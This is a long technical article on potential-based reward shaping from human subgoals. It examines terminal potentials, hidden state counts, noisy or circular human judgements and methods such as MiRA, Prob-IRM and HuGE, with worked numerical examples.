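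The reasoning holds only if the training setup meets several conditions. When an episode ends, the shaping rewards must not leave a remainder that depends on the agent's behaviour. The learner must observe everything the potential depends on, and the shaping rewards must account for any change in the potential during training. The task reward must be present and correct, and training must last long enough. A programmer can break most of these conditions without noticing, and wrong subgoals can then change what the agent ends up learning.

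### What is left when an episode ends

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total reward for an episode of T steps as

G' = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where G is the total task reward and G' is the total with shaping. The middle term depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence, and it disappears only if the terminal potential is zero.

In the building example, a small leftover potential is enough to change the result. With a counting potential and a height of 0.01, an agent that takes the 20-step route has a count of two when it reaches the exit. If the program doesn't reset the potential, the agent keeps 0.02, which is worth 0.99²⁰ × 0.02, or 0.016, at the start. That is about twice the difference between the two routes.

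| Terminal potential | 19-step route | 20-step route |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 0.835 | 0.826 |
| Left at the final count | 0.835 | 0.843 |

Without the reset, any height above 0.0051 makes the longer route optimal. The limit for a plain bonus at each doorway was 0.0046, so a counting potential that keeps its final value is only slightly safer than the bonuses it was meant to replace.

The damage grows with the height. A route through both doorways beats a direct one that is k steps shorter if

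0.99ᵏ × (1 + 2 × 0.99η) > 1

At a height of 0.01, the agent will accept a detour of one extra step. At a height of 0.1, it will accept 17.

Grześ (2017) proposed the usual remedy, a potential of zero in every terminal state. According to Bahrpeyma, Grześ also showed that an agent trained without this condition can converge to a different solution. Bahrpeyma adds that designers who learn a potential from data must impose the condition, because training won't automatically produce it.

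Okudo and Yamada don't show such a reset. Their pseudocode sets the potential to η times the count on every step of an episode, including the last. Their proof sums rewards over infinitely many steps, so it doesn't address potential left over when an episode ends, although all their tasks had an end or a time limit. The code they ran may have differed. Even if it didn't, their navigation experiments would hardly reveal the problem, because a height of a hundredth of the goal reward makes only very short detours worthwhile.

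Müller and Kudenko point out that the potential must also be zero when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes such a potential as effectively dependent on time, because it drops to zero on the last step. The agent then loses everything it has earned from subgoals, and the loss is attributed to whatever it was doing when time ran out. If the limit is only there for training and isn't part of the task, the learner can instead treat the task as continuing from the last state and use its own estimate of the value from there onward. The potential then doesn't need to be reset to zero.

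*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero terminal potentials to give shaping a stronger effect on learning, even though this may change the optimal policy. The paper notes that when a task gives reward only at the goal, a terminal potential of zero gives every failed attempt the same return. An agent that passes both doorways and then runs out of time scores the same as one that never leaves the starting room.

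This trade-off matters most for learners that evaluate an attempt by its total reward. A learner that updates its estimates after every step still receives 0.0099 at the first doorway, whatever happens later.

### A count that the learner cannot see

A counting potential can still cause problems with a reset at the exit, because it depends on which subgoals the agent has already achieved, while the learner may see only where the agent is now. In Okudo and Yamada's four-rooms task, the agent's table had entries for each cell of the grid but no record of how many subgoals the agent had achieved.

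Their proof does not deal with this mismatch. It concludes that

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(h)

and argues that, because Φ(h) doesn't depend on the action, the best action stays the same. The left side refers to a state and the right side to a history. Two agents can stand in the same cell with different histories, and the equation then assigns two values to a single table entry. The proof works for a learner that keeps a separate entry for each history, or for each combination of state and count. It does not cover a learner that sees only the cell.

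The difference can change the route. Suppose the two routes meet in a hall one step from the exit, the height is 0.01, and the program correctly resets the potential at the end. An agent that arrives by the shorter route has a count of zero and earns 1 for its last step. An agent that arrives through the doorways has to give back 0.02, so it earns 0.98. A table without the count has one entry for this step. If half the visits come by each route, the entry settles at about 0.99, and the learner compares the first moves as follows:

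| First move | True total with shaping | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the shorter route | 0.835 | 0.826 |
| Toward the doorways | 0.826 | 0.834 |

The learner credits the doorways with the whole 0.02, but when the shaping takes it back, half of the loss counts against the shorter route. The doorways therefore look better whether the agent uses them rarely or almost always. The theorem's claim about total rewards is still true, and the agent would earn more by the shorter route, but a learner that builds each estimate from the estimate for the next cell won't find that out. A learner that used the actual total from each episode would rank the routes correctly.

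At the height Okudo and Yamada used, this distortion is again equivalent to only a step or two, which is consistent with the short routes their trained agents took in four-rooms.

The solution is to include the count in the learner's state. The counting potential then becomes an ordinary potential over position and count, so the original theorem applies. In Ng and colleagues' flag task, the state already included the flags the agent had picked up. In the building, two subgoals would triple the size of the table, and what the agent learns in a cell at one count would not carry over to the same cell at another.

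The observations sometimes partly show how many subgoals an agent has achieved. In the pick-and-place task, the robot observes the positions of its gripper and the box, so it can usually tell whether it is holding the box. But if it drops the box, the count of achieved subgoals stays at two, even though the scene looks much as it did before the robot achieved any.

Bahrpeyma sets out more generally what the learner has to observe. If the potential depends on a schedule, like Gu and colleagues' potential, which falls with each step, adding the time to the state is enough. If it depends on a summary that can be updated from one step to the next, such as a count, the learner needs that summary. If it depends on the full history and no such summary exists, no finite extension of the state restores the standard setting, and any guarantee has to refer to histories.

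People's judgements about actions raise a similar difficulty. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that when the potential depends on both state and action, the agent learns a value for each action that is too low by that action's potential. Recommending an action therefore makes it look worse after learning, unless the agent adds the potential back before choosing. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues found in 2022 that a method for converting arbitrary advice into such a potential could still alter the optimal policy.

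### Revising subgoals during training

People learn from watching an agent, so they may want to move or withdraw a subgoal partway through training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed how to allow this. The shaping reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

Here k is the step number. The shaping reward adds the new potential when the agent arrives in a state and subtracts the same amount when the agent next leaves, so the middle terms still cancel.

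Suppose the agent has passed the first doorway and is in a state with potential 0.01 when the person withdraws the doorway as a mistaken subgoal. The shaping reward for the next step is 0.99 × 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, so the agent loses the credit it received. If the program used the new potential for both states, the shaping reward would be zero and the agent would keep the 0.01. A designer can avoid this by revising subgoals only between episodes, when the terminal potential has already removed any credit.

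The cancellation doesn't depend on why the potential changed. Bahrpeyma accepts human feedback as a source of revision, but is more cautious about a potential that depends on the learner's own policy or stored experience. A person who moves a subgoal in response to the agent's current behaviour would create such a potential. The reward would then depend on something outside the task's state, as it does with a hidden count, and Bahrpeyma warns against claiming invariance for the original task in that case. Wiewiora's equivalence also fails when the potential changes, so shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the learner's initial value estimates.

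Many modern learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the person revises the subgoals, steps already in the buffer may still carry shaping rewards based on the old ones.

Take a potential that is positive only in the first doorway, and suppose the person raises it from 0.1 to 0.3. The memory holds one step into the doorway and one step out of it. A program can treat them in different ways:

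| Treatment of stored steps | Entering | Leaving | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both rewards as recorded | 0.099 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Update only the potential of the state entered | 0.297 | −0.1 | 0.198 |
| Update both potentials | 0.297 | −0.3 | 0 |

Updating only one side turns the shaping into a bonus of 0.198 for passing through the doorway. Discounted to the start, the bonus is worth 0.186, more than 20 times the difference between the two routes. Bahrpeyma notes that no version of the theorem covers this mismatch.

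Leaving the stored rewards unchanged is safe only if they were all computed from the same potential. If the memory holds recent steps into the doorway and old steps out of it, the learner combines 0.297 with −0.1 and gets the same false bonus.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* takes the third approach after each update of its potential, so at any moment the learner faces ordinary shaping with a single potential. But as Bahrpeyma points out, each update changes the problem slightly. The successive problems all have the same optimal policies, but the theorem doesn't establish that a neural network will learn well while its targets keep changing.

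### The task reward has to carry the goal

Shaping that meets all these conditions gives every policy the same total shaping reward. In the building, this total is zero for either route and for an agent that never leaves its starting position. Without a task reward, every policy would be optimal. So human subgoals in potential form can't replace a missing reward for success, however good the subgoals are.

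Müller and Kudenko also conclude, from their limits on the potential, that the incentive to reach the goal has to come from the task reward. A potential can satisfy these limits only if reaching the goal earns a higher reward than an ordinary step. If every step has the same reward, including the last, no potential can make finishing at the goal attractive and other endings unattractive on the first update.

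Policy invariance preserves the optimal policies of the task reward even when that reward is wrong, as when Robo-Dopamine misjudges success. Bahrpeyma therefore limits the guarantee to methods that add shaping to a task reward. It doesn't cover methods that replace the task reward with a learned one, unless a separate proof connects the two rewards.

The person may also have a good reason that the reward leaves out. Suppose they marked the doorways because the shorter route passes through a room where someone is sleeping. The subgoals look wrong by the task reward, which counts only reaching the exit and the time taken, but right by the person's standard. An agent with a correctly built potential will still learn to walk through the bedroom. To change that, the designer has to put the preference into the task reward, where it can affect which policy is best.

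### How long the agent needs to recover

The theorem identifies the best policies but sets no deadline for finding them. The spike potential in four-rooms shows how wide this gap can be. It depends only on the agent's position, so it involves no hidden count, and it is zero at the goal. Yet after 1,000 episodes, Okudo and Yamada's agents with this potential still needed 552 steps on average, compared with 24.9 for agents without shaping. Since episodes stopped at 1,000 steps, this would be consistent with about half the runs failing. (The paper reports no significant differences in final performance between the four methods, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.)

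Bahrpeyma describes work by Laud and DeJong (2003) that helps predict learning speed from the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time can depend on the size of a critical region instead of the whole task. In the building, the doorways cut the horizon from 20 decisions to 7 along the longer route but leave it at 19 along the shorter one. The wrong subgoals therefore speed up learning only on the longer route, which the agent would do better to avoid.

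Gupta and colleagues (2022) analysed a method that explores by seeking out novelty. Bahrpeyma summarises their result as showing that certain choices of shaping provably reduce the amount of experience the method needs. He presents both analyses as partial accounts, and as he describes them, neither gives a general formula for how many extra attempts a given error in the potential will cause.

For a learner with a table, a rough calculation is possible. Suppose an entry starts too high because of a bad potential, and the estimates for the states that follow are already correct. With a learning rate of 0.01, as in four-rooms, each visit removes 1 percent of the remaining error. To bring the error below 0.0083, the difference between the two routes, the agent needs about this many visits:

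| Initial error | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 248 |
| 1 | 477 |

The number of visits rises slowly with the size of the error, which is encouraging for a designer who has set the height badly. But the agent has to make these visits in every state that the potential overrates, and the actual numbers will be higher because the estimates for later states are usually wrong at first too.

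An entry that is too low can take far longer to correct than one that is too high. The agent seeks out overrated states, and each visit lowers the estimate. It avoids underrated states, so their estimates don't improve unless it explores them by chance. An agent that has settled on the doorways may not try the rest of the shorter route within a realistic training period. Since its route is only 1 percent worse than the best one, a designer looking at its success rate would see nothing wrong.

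### A web agent that gives up strict invariance

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* relaxes the guarantee deliberately. Its training method, MiRA, comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and teaches a language model to complete tasks on websites. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each task into subgoals, such as opening the right page, searching for an invoice and finding its total. A checker records when the agent achieves each one. A network then learns to estimate progress P on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward becomes

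r' = r + 0.3 × [P(s') − P(s)]

The researchers chose the factor of 0.3 by trying values between 0.1 and 0.8 on separate tasks.

Their subgoals were useful but often wrong in the same sense as the doorways. They found that only about 60 percent of successful runs had completed every subgoal. Agents sometimes found valid routes that skipped one. About a fifth of the runs that completed every subgoal still failed. The share of subgoals completed predicted success better, ranking a successful run above a failed one about 84 percent of the time.

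The researchers say that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in such complex environments because nobody knows the true potentials, so they prioritise a signal that the agent can learn from. Errors in the potential are therefore to be expected, but they are a weak reason to abandon the invariant form. The theorem holds for any potential, including a poor estimate, and multiplying P(s') by γ takes almost no computation.

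The missing γ is probably the smallest of the departures, since it matters little when γ is close to 1. The method's way of estimating value is a larger one. In exact shaping, the learner's value estimates include future shaping rewards, so the estimate for each state is lower by that state's potential. These differences cancel the shaping reward when the learner compares actions. MiRA trains its main value network on task success alone, which the researchers present as protection against bias. But in the part of the update that looks only one step ahead, the separate network introduces bias, because nothing cancels the shaping reward.

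For example, suppose an action raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers estimated progress by 0.2, perhaps because it leaves the expected sequence of pages. Ignoring discounting, the one-step estimate of its advantage is 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.01, so the update discourages the action even though it makes success more likely.

The other part of the update uses the episode's total reward, which includes the agent's progress at the end of the episode because the formula doesn't reset it to zero. Suppose one approach always completes three of four subgoals and then gets stuck, while another finishes the task with probability p and otherwise makes no progress. If P matches the share of subgoals completed, the first approach earns 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.225, and the second earns 1.3p on average. The first approach never finishes the task, but it scores higher whenever p is below 0.17.

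Despite these distortions, the trained agent succeeded on 43.0 percent of 165 web tasks, compared with about 35 percent when the researchers removed the progress network. Shaping can therefore be useful without being invariant, but the researchers did not test the same progress network in an exactly invariant form, so the result doesn't show that giving up invariance helped. Their appendix proves an equivalence for the formula with γ and a fixed potential, but they used a different reward.

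The task reward in this system is also a judgement, made by a language model, of whether the agent succeeded. The researchers report that this model often accepts the right final page without checking the details of the answer. After training with MiRA, fewer runs got stuck midway, but the share that stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31 percent. The researchers saw a similar rise in all the agents they trained, so the subgoals were probably not the main cause.

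The researchers suggest gradually withdrawing the subgoal rewards during training in future work. Behboudian and colleagues had already proposed this for advice in general, reducing the shaping to zero by the end. Once the shaping is gone, a leftover at the end of the episode or a hidden count can no longer distort the rewards, but the agent still needs enough further training to unlearn its earlier estimates.

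*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* offers a different safeguard by correcting the shaping reward during training. As Bahrpeyma describes it, the method uses the learner's value estimates to stop any action that looks worse for the task from looking better once the shaping reward is added. The shaping reward therefore doesn't have to be derived from a potential, but early in training the value estimates may be no more reliable than the person's subgoals.

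## Noise and disagreement in human judgements

A person who marks the wrong doorway makes one definite mistake. Other errors vary. A sensor may miss the moment when the agent reaches a subgoal, a tired person may click on the wrong picture, and two people who know the building may mark different routes. Each fault changes the shaping reward in its own way:

| Fault | Example in the building | Effect on the shaping reward |
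|---|---|---|
| Misplaced subgoal | The mark is in a corner beside the first doorway | The agent earns the reward in the corner, every time |
| Faulty detector | A sensor sometimes reports a doorway that the agent has not reached | The agent earns the reward at random moments |
| Slips in comparisons | A person picks the wrong picture now and then | The fitted potential becomes flatter |
| Disagreement | Two people mark different routes | The pooled potential rises less on each route |

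### Errors that stay with a state

If an error is the same every time the agent visits a state, the potential plus the error is still a function of the state, so it is still a potential. The error can mislead the agent for a time, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

Suppose the marked corner is one step to the side of the first doorway, and the height is 0.01. An agent that walks straight through the doorway earns nothing there, and nothing at the second doorway either, because the subgoals count only in order. An agent that steps into the corner and back earns 0.0099, but its route takes 22 steps and is worth 0.810 instead of 0.826. The agent may learn this detour early in training. But it loses the credit at the exit, so under the conditions in the previous section, enough training will remove the detour.

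A detector that always fires on a particular doormat has the same effect as moving the subgoal to the doormat. Mistakes in recorded comparisons also become fixed errors, because the network fits one function to all the answers and that function does not change until the next refit.

### Errors drawn afresh at each evaluation

Some sources, such as a person who rates the same picture twice, give a different answer each time the program asks, so the result depends on how often it asks.

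Let each answer be the true potential plus a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. If the program asks once per visit and stores the answer, the error cancels when the agent leaves, as in Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials. If the program asks again when the agent leaves, the two errors differ and don't cancel. For the 20-step route, with a terminal potential of exactly zero, the total shaping reward varies between episodes by these amounts:

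| How the program asks | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| Once per visit | 0.010 |
| Again on leaving | 0.057 |

The second figure is almost seven times the difference between the two routes. An agent that judged the routes by their total reward would need about 360 episodes on each to reduce the standard error of the comparison to half that difference. For a learner that updates after every step, the standard deviation of each reward is 0.014 in both cases.

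Asking for a judgement of the same state twice adds variance but not bias, because the average shaping reward for each step stays the same. This holds even if the errors do not average to zero, as long as their average depends only on the state. The average judgement is then a fixed number for each state, so it is a potential.

Bias arises when the average error also depends on how or when the program requests a rating. For example, a person may rate a state 0.02 too high when the agent has just arrived, because movement looks like progress, but rate it correctly when the agent leaves. Each step then earns an extra 0.0198 on average, so wandering forever would be worth 1.98, more than the 1.16 for taking the shorter route to the exit. A program can create a similar fault if it rewards apparent gains and ignores apparent losses, because random errors can then add reward but never subtract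 it.

Q-learning adds a milder bias because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the higher estimate exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average. A lower learning rate reduces this bias by averaging over more visits.

### Pooling several people's potentials

If two people each supply a potential, their average is also a potential, because the average of their shaping rewards is the shaping reward of the average:

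(F₁ + F₂)/2 = γ × (Φ₁(s') + Φ₂(s'))/2 − (Φ₁(s) + Φ₂(s))/2

The same is true for any number of people, so disagreement alone never breaks policy invariance. Pooling also reduces errors that are independent between people, but not errors that everyone shares. With four people, the typical independent error is half as large as with one.

The cost of pooling is a weaker signal. Suppose one person marks the two doorways on the 20-step route, and another marks a staircase and a hall on the 19-step route. Each set of marks becomes a counting potential with a height of 0.01:

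| Event | First person alone | Second person alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the first doorway | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.00495 |
| Reaching the staircase | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.00495 |

The average gives each route half the reward. It still distinguishes both routes from the rest of the building, and the designer can restore the signal by doubling the height of the potential. With ten people and ten different routes, each route would get a tenth of the reward.

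Progress ratings from different people can cancel completely when averaged. For example, two people might both rate a junction 0.5, but one rates the left corridor 0.6 and the right corridor 0.4, while the other gives the opposite ratings. The average is then 0.5 for all three places, and rescaling the averages can't recover either person's preference.

The designer averages the potentials but keeps each person's subgoals separate, because combining all four marks into one ordered series would encourage the agent to visit places on both routes, and averaging the positions of two marks could put a subgoal inside a wall. With separate series, the learner has to observe both counts, which gives nine combinations instead of three.

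### Comparisons that go in a circle

Unlike ratings, comparisons can contradict one another by forming a cycle. For example, if ten people compare three states, seven might prefer A to B, seven B to C, and seven C to A.

To match these results, the Bradley–Terry model would need to score each winner ln(7/3), or 0.85, above the loser. Going around the circle from loser to winner, the scores would have to rise by 2.54 in total and still return to their starting value, which no potential can do. If a designer rewarded the agent directly for each preferred move, the agent could go from C to B to A and back to C, collecting reward on every move, like the bicycle agent.

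The model fits these judgements best by giving all three states the same score. The potential is then flat across them, so it gives the agent no guidance between them. Three 5-to-5 ties would produce the same scores, so the scores don't show whether people found the states equally good or gave contradictory answers.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, describe a method that separates these cases. It assigns each state a score s and makes the following sum as small as possible:

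Σ w(i, j) × (s(j) − s(i) − Y(i, j))²

Here Y(i, j) is how strongly people preferred state j to state i, and w(i, j) is the weight of that comparison, such as the number of answers. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly. The fitted differences are the part of the data that a potential can express. The remainder consists entirely of circles, and its size measures the inconsistency.

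Let Y be the margin in answers, so a result of 7 to 3 gives Y = 4. For the circle above, the squared margins add up to 48. The best-fitting scores are all zero, so they leave the whole 48 unexplained. For three ties, the total and the unexplained part are both zero.

Most real data would fall between these extremes. Suppose B beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, but C beats A by only 6 to 4. The margins are 4, 4 and 2, although the first two imply a margin of 8 between C and A. The best scores are −2 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C:

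| Pair | Observed margin | Fitted margin | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C over B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C over A | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Sum of squares | 36 | 24 | 12 |

A third of the squared total is inconsistent, but the order is still usable. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of measure of inconsistency a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also divide the inconsistent part into cycles of three items and longer cycles that contain no contradictory group of three. If most of the inconsistency is in cycles of three, the order of closely ranked items is doubtful, but the order of widely separated items can still be trusted. A designer could then keep the broad stages of a task and ignore the fine steps within them.

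Judgements can form a circle even when nobody has made a mistake. Jiang and colleagues point to the Condorcet paradox, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A even though each voter ranks the three consistently. One person can also produce a circle by switching criteria, for example by judging one pair of states by distance and another by how clear the path looks.

Counting answers can sometimes tell these explanations apart. A person with a consistent order can agree with at most two of the three results in a circle. If ten consistent people answer all three questions, they can therefore give at most 20 winning answers. Three results of 7 to 3 contain 21, so at least one of the ten people must have given circular answers. Three results of 6 to 4 contain only 18, which disagreement alone could explain.

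### Weighting progress by belief

An unreliable detector creates a different difficulty, because the program no longer knows which subgoals the agent has achieved. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* includes this uncertainty in the potential. Its method, Prob-IRM, learns a reward machine (an automaton that keeps track of subgoals) from noisy sensor readings. It maintains a belief b, which gives each machine state u a probability, and uses the expected potential:

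Φ(b) = Σ b(u) × Φ(u)

The shaping reward is γΦ(b') − Φ(b), where b and b' are the beliefs before and after the step. Φ(u) is the number of machine states minus the fewest events needed to reach completion from u.

The paper's example shows why a belief is useful even with a good sensor. A robot must find coffee in a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99 percent of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent. But a report of coffee has only a 65 percent chance of being true, because so many cells could produce a false alarm. If a doorway detector in the building had the same reliability and the height were 0.01, its first report would earn the agent 0.0064 instead of 0.0099.

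The Prob-IRM experiments used six tasks. Three were in an office grid: fetching coffee, fetching coffee and mail in either order, and visiting four places in sequence. The other three involved touching coloured balls that moved in a continuous space. Noisy sensors were correct with probability 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee and mail task, where the coffee and mail sensors were both noisy.

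Prob-IRM solved all six tasks at 1.0 and 0.9. At 0.8 its performance fell only in the four-place task, which the researchers attribute to one difficult set of maps. A comparison method that treated every sensor reading as true did well in five of the six tasks without noise, but much worse with noise. Prob-IRM also performed nearly as well as agents that used the belief with a correct, handmade machine. Those agents are the baseline closest to a person supplying the subgoals, and they took less time to train because they didn't have to learn the machine.

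The belief contributes more to this success than the shaping does. On the coffee task, agents reached similar final performance with and without shaping, though shaping made learning faster at every noise level. Replacing the belief with a cut-off worked when the program accepted every report with a probability above 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.9, the program rejected every report from sensors with a confidence of 0.8, and the agent learned nothing.

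With all sensors at 0.8, agents did well when the series had up to three places to visit, began to struggle with four and did very badly with five. The researchers explain that error-free examples of success become exponentially rarer as the series grows, which makes the machine hard to learn. A person who supplied the correct order would remove this obstacle, though the sensors would still be unreliable.

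Prob-IRM treats repeated reports from the same cell as independent evidence, although the error there is fixed and the repeats add no new information. If the agent stays in one cell and receives the same report three times, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Prob-IRM also calculates the task reward from this belief, so an agent could in principle earn reward by waiting where a sensor gives false reports, and policy invariance does not prevent this.

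The researchers saw little practical effect from this weakness. But when three sensors were noisy in the coffee task, the handmade machine did worse than the learned one, because the probability of false completion grew with every step, which could end episodes early. The published formula also gives the completed state the highest potential instead of zero, so the exact guarantee for tasks that end does not apply.

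### How much label noise a learner can tolerate

Random slips in comparisons mostly shrink the potential. Suppose 90 percent of careful answers favour B over A, and a share of all answers is then reversed at random. With many answers, the fitted gap between the scores changes as follows:

| Share reversed | Share of answers for B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
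| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

As the share of wrong labels rises to 50 percent, the potential becomes weaker but still points the right way, and above 50 percent it points backward. This is consistent with Müller and Kudenko's door task, where shaping became more useful once at least 60 percent of the answers were correct. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* also tested a different training loss that theory suggests is better suited to noisy labels, but it did not improve performance.

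The same error rate may be more harmful when the fitted score is the whole reward rather than a potential. *TREND* (2025) reports that up to 40 percent of preference labels from vision-language models can be wrong, and concludes that such labels are insufficient for learning a reward without filtering. It trains three models that identify reliable labels for one another, and also uses expert demonstrations. In the door task, labels of that accuracy were useful for a potential, though the tasks and methods differ.

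Human errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because people make more mistakes when two options look alike or differ in a detail that is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated such errors in walking, running and object-handling tasks. They used a program that compared pairs of movement clips correctly, then reversed 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of its answers. Some reversals were random, while others depended on how similar the clips were, how much force the joints used, or how unsure the reward model was.

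RIME, a leading method for filtering out random errors, sometimes did much worse when the errors depended on the clips. Methods without a filter did better than RIME in most settings. In one walking task, however, RIME did better with errors linked to joint forces than with random ones, so clip-dependent errors are not always harder to find.

Li and colleagues used the labels to learn the reward itself, so their results do not transfer directly to potentials. Mistakes in judging similar states may matter less for a potential, because they reduce small differences in the potential and leave large ones intact. But in a long task, the agent depends on small differences to get from one stage to the next.

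Real labels can be wrong more often than those in any of these simulations. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human comparisons contradicted the true reward in 60 percent of cases in one dataset of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, and in 55 percent in another. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, every preference-based method performed worse as the share of reversed labels approached 50 percent.

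People who guessed would contradict the reward in about half the cases. If the samples were large, a contradiction rate of 60 percent therefore suggests that people were judging by a different standard, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct that.

### Keeping comparisons out of the reward

A designer can avoid some of these problems by using human answers only to decide where the agent explores. HuGE (short for Human Guided Exploration), the method in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, uses the estimated distance f(s) that it fits to people's comparisons as follows:

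1. The program chooses a visited state with a probability proportional to exp(−αf(s)), so states that seem closer are more likely. The setting α controls how far it trusts the estimate. At zero, every visited state is equally likely.
2. The agent returns to the chosen state and explores at random from there.
3. A policy learns to reach any given state by imitating the paths that the agent has already taken to it.

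The human answers influence which paths the agent collects, but the policy is never trained to maximise the fitted score. Wrong answers make the agent explore in less useful places and need more time. Because of the random choice in step 1, the agent still sometimes explores from states that people underrated.

The researchers tested HuGE with 109 volunteers in 13 countries, recruited from their collaborators' acquaintances. The volunteers gave 2,678 answers about a robot that had to open three things in a simulated kitchen. The researchers suggested that each volunteer give 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned the task and did better than in a second experiment with 1,670 answers from four people. The researchers conclude that a wider variety of people did not harm performance, which is fair. But the larger group also gave 60 percent more answers, so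 the experiment doesn't show that variety helped.

The noise tests used a program instead of people. In a four-room task where the start was about 1.6 units from the goal, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the distances the program compared. More noise slowed learning, but the agent still learned to reach the goal. At a noise level of 1, the fitted score had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. If that level is a standard deviation and each distance had its own error, the program would correctly compare states in neighbouring rooms, about 0.5 apart, only 64 percent of the time.

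HuGE also worked when the program answered only if two states differed by roughly a room or more, though it learned more slowly. It succeeded about as quickly with five answers per batch as with 20 or 100, but one was clearly too few. On real robots, 130 answers were enough for a pick-and-place task and 150 for drawing a letter, but these robots also started from five demonstrations.

The case against putting noisy answers into the reward rests partly on a comparison with an agent that maximised a reward fitted to comparisons. A third agent maximised the exact reward that the program had used to generate its answers. The table gives the average remaining distance to the goal after training, where lower is better:

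| Task | HuGE | Fitted reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a block castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE did much better than the fitted reward in every task. But in the last four tasks, the exact reward did about as badly as the fitted one, so errors in the answers can't be the main reason for the failures. Either the reward itself was a poor guide or the learning algorithm explored too little. Only the results from the two navigation tasks suggest that fitting the reward hurt performance. Each figure is an average of just four runs.

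None of these agents used the fitted score as a potential. The researchers argue that an agent maximising a noisy reward can get stuck at a false peak. Using the score as a potential would remove the incentive to stay there, but the agent may still take a long time to leave, as with the spike potential. A fair test would reward the agent for reaching the goal and add shaping from a potential fitted to the same answers.

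HuGE is also limited to tasks of reaching a goal state. Its objective is for the agent to be at the goal when the episode ends, so the 19-step and 20-step routes through the building would count as equally good.

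## Systematic bias in the subgoals people choose

Pooling answers can't remove an error that everyone makes. If ten people all overlook the 19-step route and mark the two doorways, their agreement only makes the potential look more reliable than it is. The harm depends on which states people tend to pick and whether those states help an agent.

### Which states people pick

Psychologists study which subgoals people choose by teaching them a network of connected places and asking how they would travel through it. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), Solway, Diuk and colleagues had 40 participants learn a town of ten locations. Participants never saw a map, but practised naming each location's three neighbours until they knew the layout. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere in town.

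The town had two clusters of locations joined by a bottleneck that every trip between them had to use. Participants made one of the two locations at the bottleneck their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjustment for chance. Every location had three neighbours and appeared equally often in training on average, so these two differed from the rest only in their position in the layout.

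A central bus stop is a sensible choice even for someone who doesn't plan in stages, so it isn't quite a subgoal. Three further experiments left out the bus stop. Ten participants who were allowed to name the places on a route in any order tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 were quicker to judge whether a place lay on a route when that place was a bottleneck.

The last experiment used problems from the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, that had two equally short solutions. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly chose the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between regions of the puzzle, and 7 mostly chose the other.

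Most theories predict that people will choose an obvious bottleneck as a subgoal, so layouts that have one can't show which theory is right. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) therefore used 30 randomly selected networks of eight locations, many without a clear bottleneck. The researchers analysed 806 participants, after excluding 146 who navigated inefficiently. Each participant made 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones, and then answered questions about subgoals for ten trips.

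The researchers propose that people choose subgoals that keep both the route and the planning short. The amount of planning depends on how a person searches for a route, so the researchers tested several search methods. Breadth-first search examines places in order of distance from the start. Iterative deepening follows one path at a time up to a small depth, then starts again with a greater depth. A random walk moves to a random neighbour until it reaches the target.

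The table shows how much better than random guessing each account predicted participants' choices when they were asked directly for a subgoal. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better.

| Account of the choice | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|
| Betweenness (how often a place lies on shortest paths) | 5,598 |
| Planning cost with iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Planning cost with breadth-first search | 4,413 |
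| Solway and colleagues' optimal hierarchy | 3,930 |
| How often the participant had visited the place | 3,223 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 |
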